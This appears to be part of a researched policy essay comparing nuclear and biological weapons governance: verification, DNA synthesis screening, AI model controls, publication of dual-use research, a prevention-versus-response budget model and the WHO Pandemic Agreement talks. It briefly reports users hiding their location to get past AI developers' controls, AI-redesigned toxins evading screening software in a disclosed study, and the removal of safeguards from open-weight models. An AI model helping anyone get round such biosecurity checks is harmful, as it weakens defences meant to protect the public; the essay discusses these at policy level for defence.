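A large biological weapons programme might be detected, because its factories, test sites, specialised troops and thousands of employees leave traces in satellite images, trade records and scientific publications. If all detection methods together had a 20% chance of exposing such a programme each year, only about one in nine would stay secret for ten years. Chyba, who supports inspecting large production plants, thought in 2006 that members of the Biological Weapons Convention would not agree to this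 soon, and wanted to strengthen the annual declarations they are already asked to make. These declarations are still a weak tool, because nobody checks them and many members do not submit them.

Partial verification could miss small programmes. Most past programmes were small, but they never produced an effective weapon, so inspectors could have missed them without missing a serious military threat. With a contagious agent, however, a small team might be dangerous without building a factory. Verification therefore works best against biological weapons that an army would need in large amounts, which are the kind most like nuclear weapons.

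Chyba and Greninger suggested relying partly on "societal verification", in which scientists and other citizens are encouraged to report illegal work. Much of what outsiders know about the Soviet and Iraqi programmes came from insiders. But a future programme could hide its purpose from most of its staff, as Biopreparat did, and few people will risk prison or worse to expose their own government.

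Investigating a suspected attack is easier than searching for hidden weapons, because investigators have patients and samples to examine. The UN Secretary-General can already send experts to do this. The Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026) that Russia and 17 other countries asked for a review of the arrangement in October 2026. A review could improve investigators' methods or give governments more opportunities to obstruct them.

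### Nuclear-style rules for American scientists

A government can apply nuclear security methods to its own laboratories without a treaty. In 2009 Franz and colleagues argued that the United States should not extend its use of these methods. Nuclear security depends on guarding rare materials and screening the people who work with them, and Franz and colleagues thought neither would work for biology. Pathogens are cheap and easy to obtain. They also wrote that "proliferation of the biotechnologies is essentially complete," as powerful tools had already reached secondary schools and home laboratories.

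They were particularly doubtful about looking for a threat that might involve one person in ten million. Suppose that 15,000 people work with dangerous pathogens, and that a psychological test wrongly flags 1% of harmless people. The test would wrongly flag about 150 of them. If one person in ten million is dangerous, the chance that the group contains even one dangerous person is only about 0.15%.

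Scientists with access to anthrax are not a random sample of humanity, though, and the Justice Department believed that one of them had sent the 2001 letters. If one of the 15,000 were dangerous, screening would be far more worthwhile. The test would still flag about 150 innocent people for each dangerous one it could catch, so a flag would make more sense as a reason to investigate someone than to dismiss them.

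Controls on pathogens and knowledge about them hinder the research that produces vaccines and treatments. Franz and colleagues warned that overregulation could make the United States more vulnerable, and thought some scientists had already chosen less controversial subjects. They gave no figures, and said nobody can estimate what is lost when research doesn't happen.

In *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on select agent research in the United States* (2010), Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues tried to measure how the rules of 2001 and 2002 affected research by comparing papers on anthrax and Ebola published before and after them. The number of papers and researchers grew, which contradicts the most pessimistic predictions. But each paper took roughly two to five times as much research funding as before. Some of that increase may come from the surge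 in biodefence funding after the anthrax letters, because the money paid for new buildings and for projects that took years to produce results.

Strict rules probably made research on listed pathogens slower and more expensive, but did not stop it. This evidence supports a narrower complaint than the editorial's warning about health and security. The delay and expense could be justified for smallpox, which is hard to find outside the laboratories that hold it. They are harder to justify for a microbe that an attacker could collect from soil or a sick animal.

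### Screening orders for DNA

Many laboratories now buy made-to-order DNA instead of extracting it from an organism. The supplier can compare each ordered sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and check that the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. This screening is probably biology's closest equivalent to guarding enriched uranium, because checks at one supplier can affect many possible attackers.

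Many of the largest gene synthesis companies have screened orders voluntarily since 2009. Their trade group has estimated that its members account for about 80% of the market, but this does not mean that screening would stop 80% of attackers, because an attacker has reason to choose a supplier that doesn't screen. Screening works well only if nearly every supplier does it.

Legal requirements for screening are still patchy. In 2024 the Biden administration published a framework under which federally funded scientists would have to buy synthetic DNA from companies that screen orders. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a new version. At the start of 2026 no American law required every company to screen. A Senate bill introduced early that year, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, would direct the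 Commerce Department to require it. The European Commission proposed mandatory screening in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act, and Britain has published voluntary guidance.

A law in one country would not cover suppliers elsewhere, and laboratories can increasingly make DNA themselves with benchtop machines. Manufacturers could build screening into the machines, but regulators would have to make sure owners did not disable it.

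Screening also depends on recognising a dangerous sequence. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported that AI could redesign known toxins so that some screening software no longer recognised them. The team warned the software's developers before publishing. The developers improved their products, but some designs still got through. The team made none of the redesigned toxins, so it did not find out how many would work.

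Even perfect screening would not affect someone who already has a pathogen or can collect it from nature. Uranium ore is also found in nature, but turning it into a weapon requires an enrichment plant, while a natural pathogen may need no equivalent step.

### Controlling AI models and biological data

An AI model that runs on its developer's computers is easier to control than a pathogen. The developer can refuse dangerous requests, check who its customers are and close accounts. Anthropic's cases of scientists who hid their location show that determined users sometimes get past such controls, but that a developer can find them afterwards.

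Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can copy the model, run it privately and try to remove its safeguards. Copying the file leaves the original intact, so an inventory would be no more useful than it is for bacteria.

Specialised AI tools for designing proteins or genomes are especially hard to regulate. Many are free to download, and academic groups can train them with far less computing power than a leading chatbot needs. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report large AI models, with a computing-power threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

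The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. The accompanying code of practice lists help with biological weapons among those risks. The European Commission has been able to enforce the requirements since August 2026. A small biological design tool could fall outside these duties, because the Act identifies the most powerful models partly by how much computing was used to train them.

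Developers can also leave dangerous data out of a model's training, as the Stanford and Arc Institute team did, but someone else may be able to train the model on that data later. One response would be to keep the most hazardous new data in a restricted database and let approved scientists use it there. This would do little to control the many pathogen genomes already public. It could matter more for future experiments that measure how particular genetic changes affect a virus, since a model may learn more from those results than from genomes alone.

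Existing American law on biological data mostly protects information about people rather than restricting information about pathogens. Since April 2025, for example, the government has restricted bulk transfers of Americans' genetic data to China, Russia and several other countries, but the rule does not stop anyone from publishing the genome of a virus.

Restrictions on data would also affect scientists who design vaccines and monitor outbreaks, so a narrow rule would be easier to justify than a general one. But regulators would have to decide which results are dangerous before they know what future models could do with them.

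### Why nuclear secrecy is a poor model

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, kept its designs secret from the beginning. In 1946 the United States passed a law that made information about nuclear weapons automatically secret, even if a private citizen discovered it. Lawyers call such information "born secret".

Bomb designs were never completely secret. In the 1960s Livermore asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information, and experts considered their design workable. In 1979 the US government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. These failures of secrecy did not give anyone a bomb, because building one also requires fissile material.

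Biology has no physical barrier as strong as the difficulty of getting weapons-grade uranium, although a lack of hands-on skill still stops many beginners from using published knowledge. Secrecy would therefore be more valuable in biology than in nuclear physics, but to achieve it a government would have to hide knowledge that hospitals, drug companies and universities worldwide use every day. Chyba and Greninger point out that even basic research on the immune system that involves no pathogen can suggest new ways to cause disease.

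Keeping a defence secret can also do harm. If a government developed an effective new antibiotic and kept it secret in case of an attack, patients with infections that resist existing drugs would die in the meantime. Chyba and Greninger considered this unacceptable. A reserve of secret countermeasures would make sense only if doctors already had plenty of others.

### Should scientists publish hazardous findings?

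In 2001 Australian researchers trying to control wild mice reported that they had unexpectedly made a mouse virus much deadlier. A US National Research Council panel later recommended reviewing several kinds of risky experiment before they begin, and asked scientists and journal editors to consider security before publishing. Its proposals bound only researchers with federal funding, so private companies could decide whether to follow them.

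The largest dispute came in 2011, when teams in the Netherlands and the United States altered bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. NSABB, the US government's biosecurity advisory board, recommended that the journals leave out the methods. It changed its advice in 2012 after seeing revised papers, though its members were divided over the Dutch one. Both papers were published in full. The Dutch government also required the Dutch team to get an export licence before publishing, treating the manuscript somewhat like a shipment of sensitive equipment.

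Supporters of publication argued that health authorities could use the details to look for similar changes in wild viruses, and that other scientists needed them to check the work. Opponents replied that surveillance of birds was too limited for the information to be of much use. They also stressed that scientists could always publish the method later but could not withdraw it once it was public.

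That last point is a good reason for caution, but only if the information would otherwise stay secret. By the time NSABB intervened, the researchers had discussed the work at conferences and reviewers had read the papers. The government also had no practical system for giving the missing details to foreign scientists who needed them. Reviewing an experiment before it starts avoids both problems, but reviewers then have to judge results that nobody has seen. The Australian team did not expect its result, so reviewers might well have approved the experiment.

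Rules about publication also have to describe what they restrict, and Chyba and Greninger noted that a detailed list of the most worrying experiments could give less competent groups ideas. They still favoured exploring such oversight, because most terrorists would copy methods from legitimate scientists instead of inventing their own. Limiting a few discoveries could therefore hinder people the rules would never reach directly.

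### When secret defence looks like attack

Scientists preparing a defence against a biological weapon may need to study how the weapon would work. The Biological Weapons Convention allows work with dangerous agents for protective purposes, so the same experiment can be legal or illegal depending on why a government is doing it. An outsider who sees only the experiment can't be sure whether it is legal.

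In 2001 the *New York Times* revealed that the United States had been conducting secret research of this kind, including work to reproduce steps the Soviet programme was believed to have taken. Chyba and Greninger regarded such work as legitimate, but warned that other governments could take it for an offensive programme if news of it leaked. They worried more about creating altered pathogens that no adversary was known to have. Such research might reveal a threat in time to prepare for it, or it might make the United States a leading cause of the arms race it was trying to avoid.

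One proposal would require White House approval and congressional oversight for a list of experiments, and would create a permanent body with access to all classified biodefence work. This could stop an agency from starting reckless work. It would do less to reassure Russia or China, which would have no reason to trust a secret American committee.

Nuclear powers openly possess nuclear weapons, so their research on missile defence may worry a rival but does not suggest a hidden violation. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention, however, have all promised to have no biological weapons, so a single secret laboratory can raise doubts about whether a country is keeping its word.

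Openness helps, but it does not prevent accusations. The United States openly funded work to make laboratories in Ukraine safer and better at detecting disease, and Russia says the programme was a cover for military research. In September 2026 the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, again complained that some countries carry out military biological work abroad under peaceful pretexts, according to Sputnik's *俄外长：一系列国家的军事生物活动引发严重质疑* (2026). A month later a Russian diplomat told a UN committee that Moscow was still waiting for American answers about Ukraine, according to *МИД* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster RT.

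Russia had already asked the Security Council in November 2022 to investigate its claims. Only China voted with it, while the United States, Britain and France voted against and the other ten members abstained. The BWC has no inspectors who could have examined the laboratories and published their findings.

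## How should effort be divided between prevention and response?

Inspections, DNA screening and laboratory rules can stop a catastrophe from starting, while vaccines, masks and contact tracing limit the harm after it has started. No government can afford all of these measures, so it has to divide its spending between prevention and response, and the best split for nuclear weapons may be a bad one for pandemics.

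### A model with a fixed budget

Economists call spending that makes a loss less likely "self-protection" and spending that makes it less severe "self-insurance". In *Strategic Risk Reduction*, Chong (2026) traces the analysis of both to a 1972 paper by Ehrlich and Becker. For a company worried about hackers, a firewall is self-protection and a backup is self-insurance.

Suppose a government has 10 units of money and spends x on prevention and y on response. If it spent nothing, the chance of a catastrophe would be p and the harm would be L. Prevention lowers the chance to p/(1 + ax) and response lowers the harm to L/(1 + by), where a and b measure how well each kind of spending works. Multiplying the chance by the harm gives

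expected harm = p × L / [(1 + ax)(1 + by)]

This is smallest when one more unit of either kind of spending would cut the expected harm by the same proportion, which happens when a/(1 + ax) = b/(1 + by). Rearranging gives

x − y = 1/b − 1/a

If the right-hand side is more than 10, the whole budget should go to prevention. If it is less than −10, everything should go to response. A more dangerous threat may deserve a larger budget, but in this model it doesn't change the best split, because neither p nor L appears in the answer.

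Let a measure how well prevention works and b how well response works. The values below are invented. For nuclear weapons, let a = 1, because a bomb needs fissile material, and b = 0.05, because nobody can do much for a city after an explosion. Then 1/b − 1/a is 19, and all the money goes to prevention. For biology, let a = 0.5, because a pandemic has more possible sources, and b = 1, because countermeasures can save many people. Then 1/b − 1/a is −1, so the best split is 4.5 units for prevention and 5.5 for response.

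The table gives the expected harm that remains, as a share of what it would be with no spending.

| Prevention, response | Nuclear | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 0 | 9% | 17% |
| 4.5, 5.5 | 14% | 5% |
| 0, 10 | 67% | 9% |

With these values, a government that divided its pandemic budget the way it divides its nuclear budget would face about three and a half times as much expected harm as it would under the best split. The exact split matters much less than avoiding the extremes. An even split would be almost as good as the best one.

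### What would change the answer

The nuclear result is fairly sensitive to b. If response worked about twice as well as assumed, with b above 0.09, some money should go to it. Some should also go to response if the budget exceeded 19 units, because the returns on prevention would eventually diminish. The model also leaves out a few measures that cost almost nothing, such as telling people to stay indoors for two days after a nuclear explosion, which could save many of those downwind.

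The biological result can move in either direction, as the next table shows. Each row changes one assumption and keeps the others.

| Change to the biological case | Prevention | Response |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Response works as badly as for nuclear weapons (b = 0.05) | 10 | 0 |
| Half the expected harm comes from pathogens that no response can slow | 8.3 | 1.7 |
| Prevention hardly works (a = 0.05) | 0 | 10 |
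| Outbreaks that prevention can't affect add as much expected harm again | 1.5 | 8.5 |

The last row roughly accounts for natural outbreaks, which vaccines can limit but inspections and DNA screening can't prevent. It exaggerates the effect, because governments can prevent some natural outbreaks, for example by making animal markets safer. Not every response measure helps against natural disease, either. Chyba (2002), in *Toward Biological Security*, points out that a smallpox vaccine stockpile prepares for a disease that no longer exists in nature.

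A strong response may also deter attackers if they expect it to make an attack fail. Spending on response would then lower both the chance of an attack and the harm from one, which is another reason to move money towards it.

The assumption of diminishing returns is doubtful for a contagious disease. Cutting R from 3 to 1.65 lowers the share of people who eventually catch the disease only from 94% to 67%. Cutting it by another third, to 1.1, lowers the share to 18%, and a little more effort stops the epidemic. The first part of the spending therefore buys less than the next part. A government that could afford only a weak response might do better to spend on prevention, even if a richer country would do better with a strong response.

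The formula also assumes that the goal is to minimise average harm. If a government considers twice as many deaths to be four times as bad, the best biological split becomes 2.3 units for prevention and 7.7 for response, because response makes the worst outcomes smaller. Even the nuclear budget would then include about 0.7 units for response.

Chong studies two other goals that are common in finance. "Value-at-Risk" at the 99% level is the loss that has no more than a 1% chance of being exceeded. A planner who minimised it would ignore a pandemic once its chance fell below 1%, however many people it might kill. Chong proves that this goal never requires a mixture of the two kinds of spending. "Tail Value-at-Risk", which averages the losses in the worst 1% of cases, can favour a mixture. It is the better guide for rare disasters because it includes losses from catastrophes that have less than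 a 1% chance of happening.

Chong also lets spending on prevention and spending on response affect each other's cost. More of one makes the other more expensive if they compete for the same staff, and cheaper if they share equipment or information. Both happen in biology. A virologist who is inspecting laboratories can't spend the same day developing a vaccine, but a good diagnostic laboratory can both investigate a suspicious accident and test patients in an epidemic.

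### Should prevention come first anyway?

One argument for putting prevention first is that some people die whatever the response, and the fastest pathogens would spread around the world before a vaccine arrived. Nobody knows in advance whether the next pathogen will spread that fast. As the table shows, the best split moves to 8.3 units for prevention if such fast pathogens account for half the expected harm. The argument is stronger if an engineered pandemic could end civilisation, because nobody could then learn from a failed response.

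Some prevention also takes little effort and removes a risk entirely. If a laboratory decides not to make a dangerous virus more contagious, the more contagious version can't escape from it, though scientists lose whatever they would have learned by making it.

The main argument against relying on prevention alone is that it has to work in too many places. Suppose that 100 laboratories, groups and animal markets each have an independent 1% chance of starting a pandemic in the next ten years. The chance that at least one of them does is 63%. Halving the risk at every one, or eliminating it at half of them, would lower this to 39%. That is a large benefit, but the remaining risk is high enough that it would be reckless not to prepare a response.

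Chyba accepted that preventing an attack is better than coping with one, but noted that the anthrax letters had shown an attack could come with little or no warning. His preference for defence rested partly on how hard it is to stop each kind of weapon from spreading. He ranked nuclear weapons as the easiest to stop, biological weapons as harder, and computer attacks as the hardest. Nobody could inspect every computer, so protection against computer attacks has to rely mostly on defence.

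Advocates of prevention and advocates of response can both be right, but about different pathogens. Prevention deserves priority for the few experiments that could produce a pathogen no response could contain. Prevention alone is a poor strategy, though, because influenza will keep producing new strains whatever laboratories do.

### What cost-benefit estimates cover

By one estimate, the worldwide benefits of eradicating smallpox were more than 400 times the cost. But that campaign succeeded, and smallpox was unusually well suited to eradication, so we can't use the figure to predict the return on the next health programme.

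*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) estimates the value of scientific research in general. In Clancy's preferred model, a dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year, including the long-run effects of science on income and health.

Faster science could also help people engineer dangerous viruses. Clancy calculated that, leaving aside threats to civilisation, these new dangers would outweigh the benefits of faster science only if they killed about 0.15% of the population every year. That is currently about 12 million people a year, far more than in the forecasts Clancy used. If the model is right, preventing pandemics by slowing science as a whole would probably do more harm than good. This does not count against a narrow measure such as DNA screening, which leaves nearly all research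 unaffected.

The forecasts come from a 2022 tournament with 170 participants. About half were specialists in the risks and half were "superforecasters", people with a good record of predicting near-term events. They debated each other and then estimated the chance of a pandemic that kills more than 1% of humanity within five years. The table gives the median answers.

| Type of pathogen | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
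|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetically engineered | Superforecasters | 0.25% | 1.5% | 4% |
| Genetically engineered | Specialists | 1.22% | 8% | 10.25% |
| Not engineered | Superforecasters | 0.5% | 1.69% | 3.62% |
| Not engineered | Specialists | 1% | 5% | 8.14% |

Both groups thought the two types were about equally likely to cause such a pandemic by 2100, which supports spending a good deal on response. However, the tournament took place before AI had designed a working virus, so its forecasts for engineered pathogens may now be too low.

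One per cent of humanity is about 80 million people. Combining both types, the forecasts imply at least 6 million expected deaths by 2100 according to the superforecasters, or about 15 million according to the specialists. A hypothetical programme that cost $10 billion a year and halved the risk would save a life for at most about $260,000 on the first forecast and $110,000 on the second, so even the lower forecast could justify a large budget. The calculation doesn't show how to divide the money, because the result would be the same whether the programme halved the chance of these pandemics or halved the deaths they caused.

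The specialists and superforecasters disagree much more about human extinction. Clancy found that the specialists' estimate of the annual risk was 140 times that of the superforecasters. With the specialists' figures, one version of the model implies that it is better not to speed up science if the long-run future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters, but a reader who trusts the specialists has much more reason to put prevention first, even if doing so sets research back considerably.

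### The cooperation each risk needs

Most of these benefits cross borders, so each government is tempted to let others pay. Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* treats nuclear proliferation and pandemics as examples of the same general problem, the supply of global public goods. These goods benefit people in every country, whether or not their own government helped to provide them.

Countries' efforts can combine in several ways to produce such a good. Suppose five countries make efforts of 9, 6, 5, 3 and 1. For what economists call a "best shot" good, only the largest effort counts, so the result is 9. For a "weakest link" good, only the smallest counts, so the result is 1. For other goods, such as reducing carbon emissions, the efforts add up to 24.

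Brown and Susskind (2020), in *International cooperation during the COVID-19 pandemic*, classify the discovery of a vaccine as best shot, since everyone can benefit if one country succeeds. They classify containment as weakest link, because a single country that fails to control a disease can export it to the rest. For example, raising the lowest country's effort from 1 to 3 would triple containment, while raising the highest country's effort from 9 to 11 would add nothing. A rich country may therefore protect itself best by paying for clinics and laboratories in other countries.

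Chyba describes how smallpox reached Yugoslavia in 1972. A family caught it while travelling through Afghanistan and took it to Iran, and from there it spread to Iraq, where a Yugoslav pilgrim caught it on the way home from Mecca. Yugoslavia then vaccinated 18 million people and quarantined about 10,000 in hotels and apartment buildings surrounded by troops and barbed wire. Better control in Afghanistan would have helped the other three countries.

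Nuclear safety depends on mutual restraint. If every other country gave up nuclear weapons, a government that secretly kept a few would be extremely powerful, so the temptation to cheat grows as others cooperate. Each country wants evidence that its rivals are keeping their promises, and treaties provide it through inspections.

Countries usually have less temptation to cheat when the goal is containing a disease. If every other country has eliminated an infection, the last one gains nothing by keeping it. It may still fail to eliminate the infection because it lacks money or staff, or because malaria is killing more of its people. Inspections would do little about that, but other countries could pay for the work. They were slow to do so even for smallpox, and the eradication campaign came close to failing. According to Brown and Susskind, the World Health Organization's regular budget covered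 only 11% of spending on the campaign.

Cheating can still be a problem during a pandemic. A government may lift restrictions early to help its own economy and leave its neighbours to deal with the resulting infections. *The Corona-Pandemic*, a game-theory study from 2020, therefore argues that countries need to cooperate and not merely coordinate their plans. Weakest-link problems call for both help and some restraint, but the help has no close equivalent in a treaty that limits warheads.

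Even a best-shot good can be hard to supply, though it seems easiest because one rich country can do it alone. In a review of Barrett's *Why Cooperate?*, Anomaly (2009) gives the example of a system to deflect an asteroid. Several countries might be able to build one, and each would prefer another to pay. Vaccine development also benefits from having several countries try. If ten independent projects each have a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 89%.

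Brown and Susskind wanted governments to coordinate such attempts through a "global Manhattan project". This nuclear analogy is reasonable as a description of the scale of the effort. But the original Manhattan Project was secret, and they wanted countries to share the results, so CERN, the European physics laboratory they also mention, is a better model. People in other countries must also be able to get doses for a discovery to protect them.

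### Surveillance as shared infrastructure

Disease surveillance makes both prevention and response easier. It can detect a laboratory leak or a new animal virus while there are still few cases, and vaccine developers can use it to decide when to start work. Chyba saw it as a defence with no good nuclear equivalent. Satellites can detect a missile launch, but the warning comes too late to stop most of the harm.

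Surveillance often depends on communication between people who each have part of the answer. In early summer 1999, crows began dying in New York City. They had West Nile virus, which had never before appeared in the western hemisphere and went on to kill seven people in the area. Chyba thought health officials could have recognised the outbreak months earlier if they had communicated better with vets.

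Brown and Susskind describe surveillance as a "threshold" good, one that works only once enough countries take part. This is true of studying a virus that has already spread, since scientists can learn how it behaves from a good sample of countries. Catching an outbreak at its source is closer to a weakest-link problem, because the country where it starts has to detect it. Testing travellers or aircraft waste water can partly make up for weak surveillance in that country, but only after people have begun carrying the infection elsewhere.

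The World Health Organization (WHO) coordinates much of this work on a small budget. In 2018 it had about $2.9 billion, which Brown and Susskind compare to the budget of a large American hospital, and only a fifth of that came from compulsory contributions. Soon after the United States left WHO in January 2026, the Trump administration proposed spending $2 billion a year to duplicate the kinds of surveillance systems the country had used as a member for a fraction of that cost. Even a very good American system would need information from countries that may prefer to share it through WHO.

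### The WHO Pandemic Agreement

WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, after more than three years of talks prompted by COVID-19. It covers both prevention and response. The adopted text (WHO, 2025) lists what national prevention plans should include, such as reducing the spread of disease from animals to people, detecting outbreaks early and making laboratories safer. Each country's obligation to do this is "subject to the availability of resources". That is realistic for a poor country, but the countries with the weakest prevention may not improve unless others pay.

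The most disputed part is an exchange in which countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of pathogens that could cause a pandemic, and in return would get a share of the resulting vaccines, tests and drugs. The text reproduced by "The World and Japan" Database (2025) puts the two sides of this exchange "on an equal footing". In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would aim to give WHO access to 20% of their production as they make it, with at least half donated and the rest sold at affordable prices. WHO would distribute these products according to need.

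Exchanging virus samples for vaccines links a weakest-link problem, which depends on the least capable country, to a best-shot problem, which depends on the most capable one. A new disease may appear in a country that can't make vaccines, while companies elsewhere need samples from that country to start developing one. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples because foreign companies were using such samples to make vaccines that Indonesia could not afford. Any delay in sharing samples gives an outbreak more time to grow before work on a vaccine begins.

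Members left the detailed rules to an annex on "pathogen access and benefit-sharing", which they have not finished. In May 2026 they gave themselves another year. Countries can't sign the agreement until members adopt the annex, and 60 countries must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect.

*PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes the two designs that negotiators discussed in July. Under the African countries' "federated" model, the country that provides a sample would keep control of the material and raw data, and users would accept binding obligations before getting access. The European Union's "hybrid" model would connect existing laboratories and databases under common rules, with different conditions for different users. Both include a laboratory network coordinated by WHO, legally binding contracts and a permanent identifier for each sample to trace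 its use.

Countries disagree about when users of pathogen data should have to promise something in return. In December 2025, more than 80 countries submitted draft standard contracts that would tie access to benefit-sharing from the start. The EU and other industrialised countries replied that strict duties at the earliest stage of research would slow it down, burden small companies and encourage users to get the data elsewhere. Pakistan answered that finding a sequence elsewhere is not the same as having timely and lawful access to it, and that countries will share more confidently if they can see what they get in return (Cullinan 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*).

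Weak obligations could leave poorer countries waiting for vaccines again while richer ones use their samples, but obligations that are too strict may keep companies out, and the 20% target applies only to manufacturers that take part. Countries also need to believe the promise of vaccines before an outbreak, because they must decide whether to share samples long before a vaccine is available.

The agreement has little power to make countries comply. A body that reviews how they carry it out must be "non-punitive" and can only make non-binding recommendations, and WHO may not order a country to impose lockdowns or vaccinate its people. Anomaly's review describes a stronger approach in the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer. Once enough countries had joined, members could restrict trade with those that stayed out, which made staying out costly. But the chemicals it banned had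 cheap substitutes, which made the duties easier to accept. Trade penalties would also be a poor response to a country that could not afford a laboratory, and they might encourage it to hide an outbreak.

The September 2026 round of talks ended without consensus. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), published by the advocacy group Third World Network, reports that negotiators were still discussing the definition of a pathogen with pandemic potential and that some delegations saw no reason to rush. WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, told negotiators in November that they did not need a perfect system, only one that works and can improve with experience.

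The ninth round ended on 13 November, again without agreement, although News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026) quotes the Brazilian co-chair as reporting considerable progress on both access and benefits. More rounds are due in January, February and March. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the target for putting the annex to the World Health Assembly. Even if the assembly adopts it then, 60 countries will still have to ratify the agreement, so it would almost certainly not be in force if a pandemic began in the summer of 2027.

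## Which lessons from nuclear governance still apply?

A pandemic could begin before the Pandemic Agreement takes effect, but governments could copy several nuclear practices without waiting for a treaty. Safeguards and warhead limits depend on counting scarce objects, so they work poorly for pathogens. Much of the rest of nuclear governance deals with human problems that also occur in biology, such as rivals misreading each other and staff making mistakes.

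### The case for the analogy

A nuclear war or a severe pandemic could kill many millions of people, including people in countries that did nothing to cause it. Pandemic responses save lives, but they start late and tend to reach poor countries last, so preventing outbreaks is very important. A few powerful states also matter in both fields. The United States and China, for example, lead the world in AI-enabled biology and have two of the three largest nuclear arsenals.

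A taboo restrains the use of both nuclear and biological weapons. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The economist Thomas Schelling thought this was partly because "no nuclear weapons" is such a simple rule, whereas "only small ones" would start an argument about how small. The same reasoning applies to biological weapons. Buchanan and colleagues report that participants in the 2026 Livermore workshop discussed a speculative future weapon, a flu-like virus that would disable soldiers without killing them. Its supporters could call it humane, which would make it a bigger threat to the taboo than a plague that nobody could justify.

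Nuclear history also suggests caution about how strong a taboo is. In a survey experiment published in 2017, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to imagine a war with Iran. Nearly 60% approved of a nuclear strike that would kill two million Iranian civilians to save 20,000 American soldiers. A president might decide differently from survey respondents, but the result makes it hard to argue that public revulsion alone has prevented nuclear war. The biological taboo may be stronger, because it covers possession as well as use. No government admits to having biological weapons, while eight openly have nuclear ones.

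### Securing weapons and employing their makers

In 1991, as the Soviet Union was breaking up, the US Congress set aside $400 million to help secure and dismantle Soviet weapons. The programme, which became known as Cooperative Threat Reduction, helped pay for safer transport and storage of warheads and for the destruction of missiles and silos. By the end of 1996, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had sent Russia all the Soviet warheads they had inherited. A related effort gave civilian research grants to weapons scientists whose salaries had collapsed, so that they would be less tempted to work for Iran or North Korea.

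The United States has helped eliminate Soviet biological weapons as well as nuclear ones. American money helped dismantle a huge Soviet anthrax plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, and in 2002 an American-led team destroyed anthrax that the Soviet army had buried on an island in the Aral Sea.

The grants seem to have helped. Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists, and reported in 2005 that about a fifth would consider working in a country such as North Korea or Iran. Those with Western grants were less likely to consider it. Scientists who applied for Western money may already have been friendlier to the West, so the grants probably explain only part of the difference.

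Securing pathogens is a longer commitment than securing uranium. In 1994 an American team flew about 600 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium out of Kazakhstan, which ended the danger at that site. A public health laboratory needs its pathogens to diagnose disease, so somebody has to keep paying for locks, training and repairs. Better laboratories also teach more people to handle dangerous microbes, but that risk is usually worth taking because the same laboratories detect outbreaks.

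Cooperative Threat Reduction has also drawn accusations from Russia, which says that Ukrainian laboratories that received American support through the programme do military research. Some workshop participants wanted the United States to counter such claims by publishing more about its biological work, and one cited State Department reports on chemical weapons as proof that a government can inform the public without revealing secrets. Inviting foreign scientists to work in the laboratories might reassure more people than publishing documents would, but neither would persuade a government that benefits from the accusation.

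### Hotlines and early warning

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. The two governments set up a direct teletype link the following year and used it during the 1967 Middle East war to explain what their forces were doing.

A government could use a biological hotline to report an accident at one of its laboratories and share the sequence of the virus. If infections double every three days, receiving that message a week earlier means starting the response with about a fifth as many cases. The call could also keep another government from mistaking the accident for an attack.

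A hotline helps only if both governments answer it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence ministry declined a call from the American defence secretary. With a biological hotline, health officials may also spend weeks unsure whether they have an unusual outbreak, so the two governments would need to agree in advance how much evidence justifies a call. Otherwise, each would tend to wait for certainty.

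Early warning transfers better than most nuclear practices. In *Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall on Bioweapons in the Age of AI*, Sherwood-Randall, who led the Belfer Center's report, says the United States needs a national system for detecting pathogens, which she compares to smoke detectors and missile-warning radar. Current U.S. systems look for known pathogens, so they could miss an engineered one. The Belfer Center proposes a dedicated fund for this work that would automatically release extra money in an emergency.

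Operators of nuclear warning systems have learned to expect false alarms. In November 1979 a training exercise loaded on the wrong computer made American screens show a massive Soviet attack. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles. Biological detectors need a similar second check. If 500 sites tested waste water once a day, and each test had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, there would be about 180 false alarms a year. Requiring a second, independent test with the same error rate would reduce that to one every five or six years.

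False alarms are a practical problem in biological detection. BioWatch, a network of air samplers that the United States began installing in large cities in 2003, had raised about 150 alarms by 2014, and none came from an attack. But a false biological alarm usually leads only to another test, whereas a false missile warning could start a war. Health agencies can therefore use much more sensitive detectors than militaries can, as long as officials don't get so used to false alarms that they ignore a real one.

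### Staff checks and accident reports

American nuclear forces screen their staff continuously and follow a "two-person rule", which forbids anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon. Psychological screening of scientists would flag many harmless people for each dangerous one, but a two-person rule in laboratories wouldn't require anyone to predict who is dangerous. The FBI's case over the 2001 anthrax letters relied partly on the hours its suspect had spent alone in a laboratory at night.

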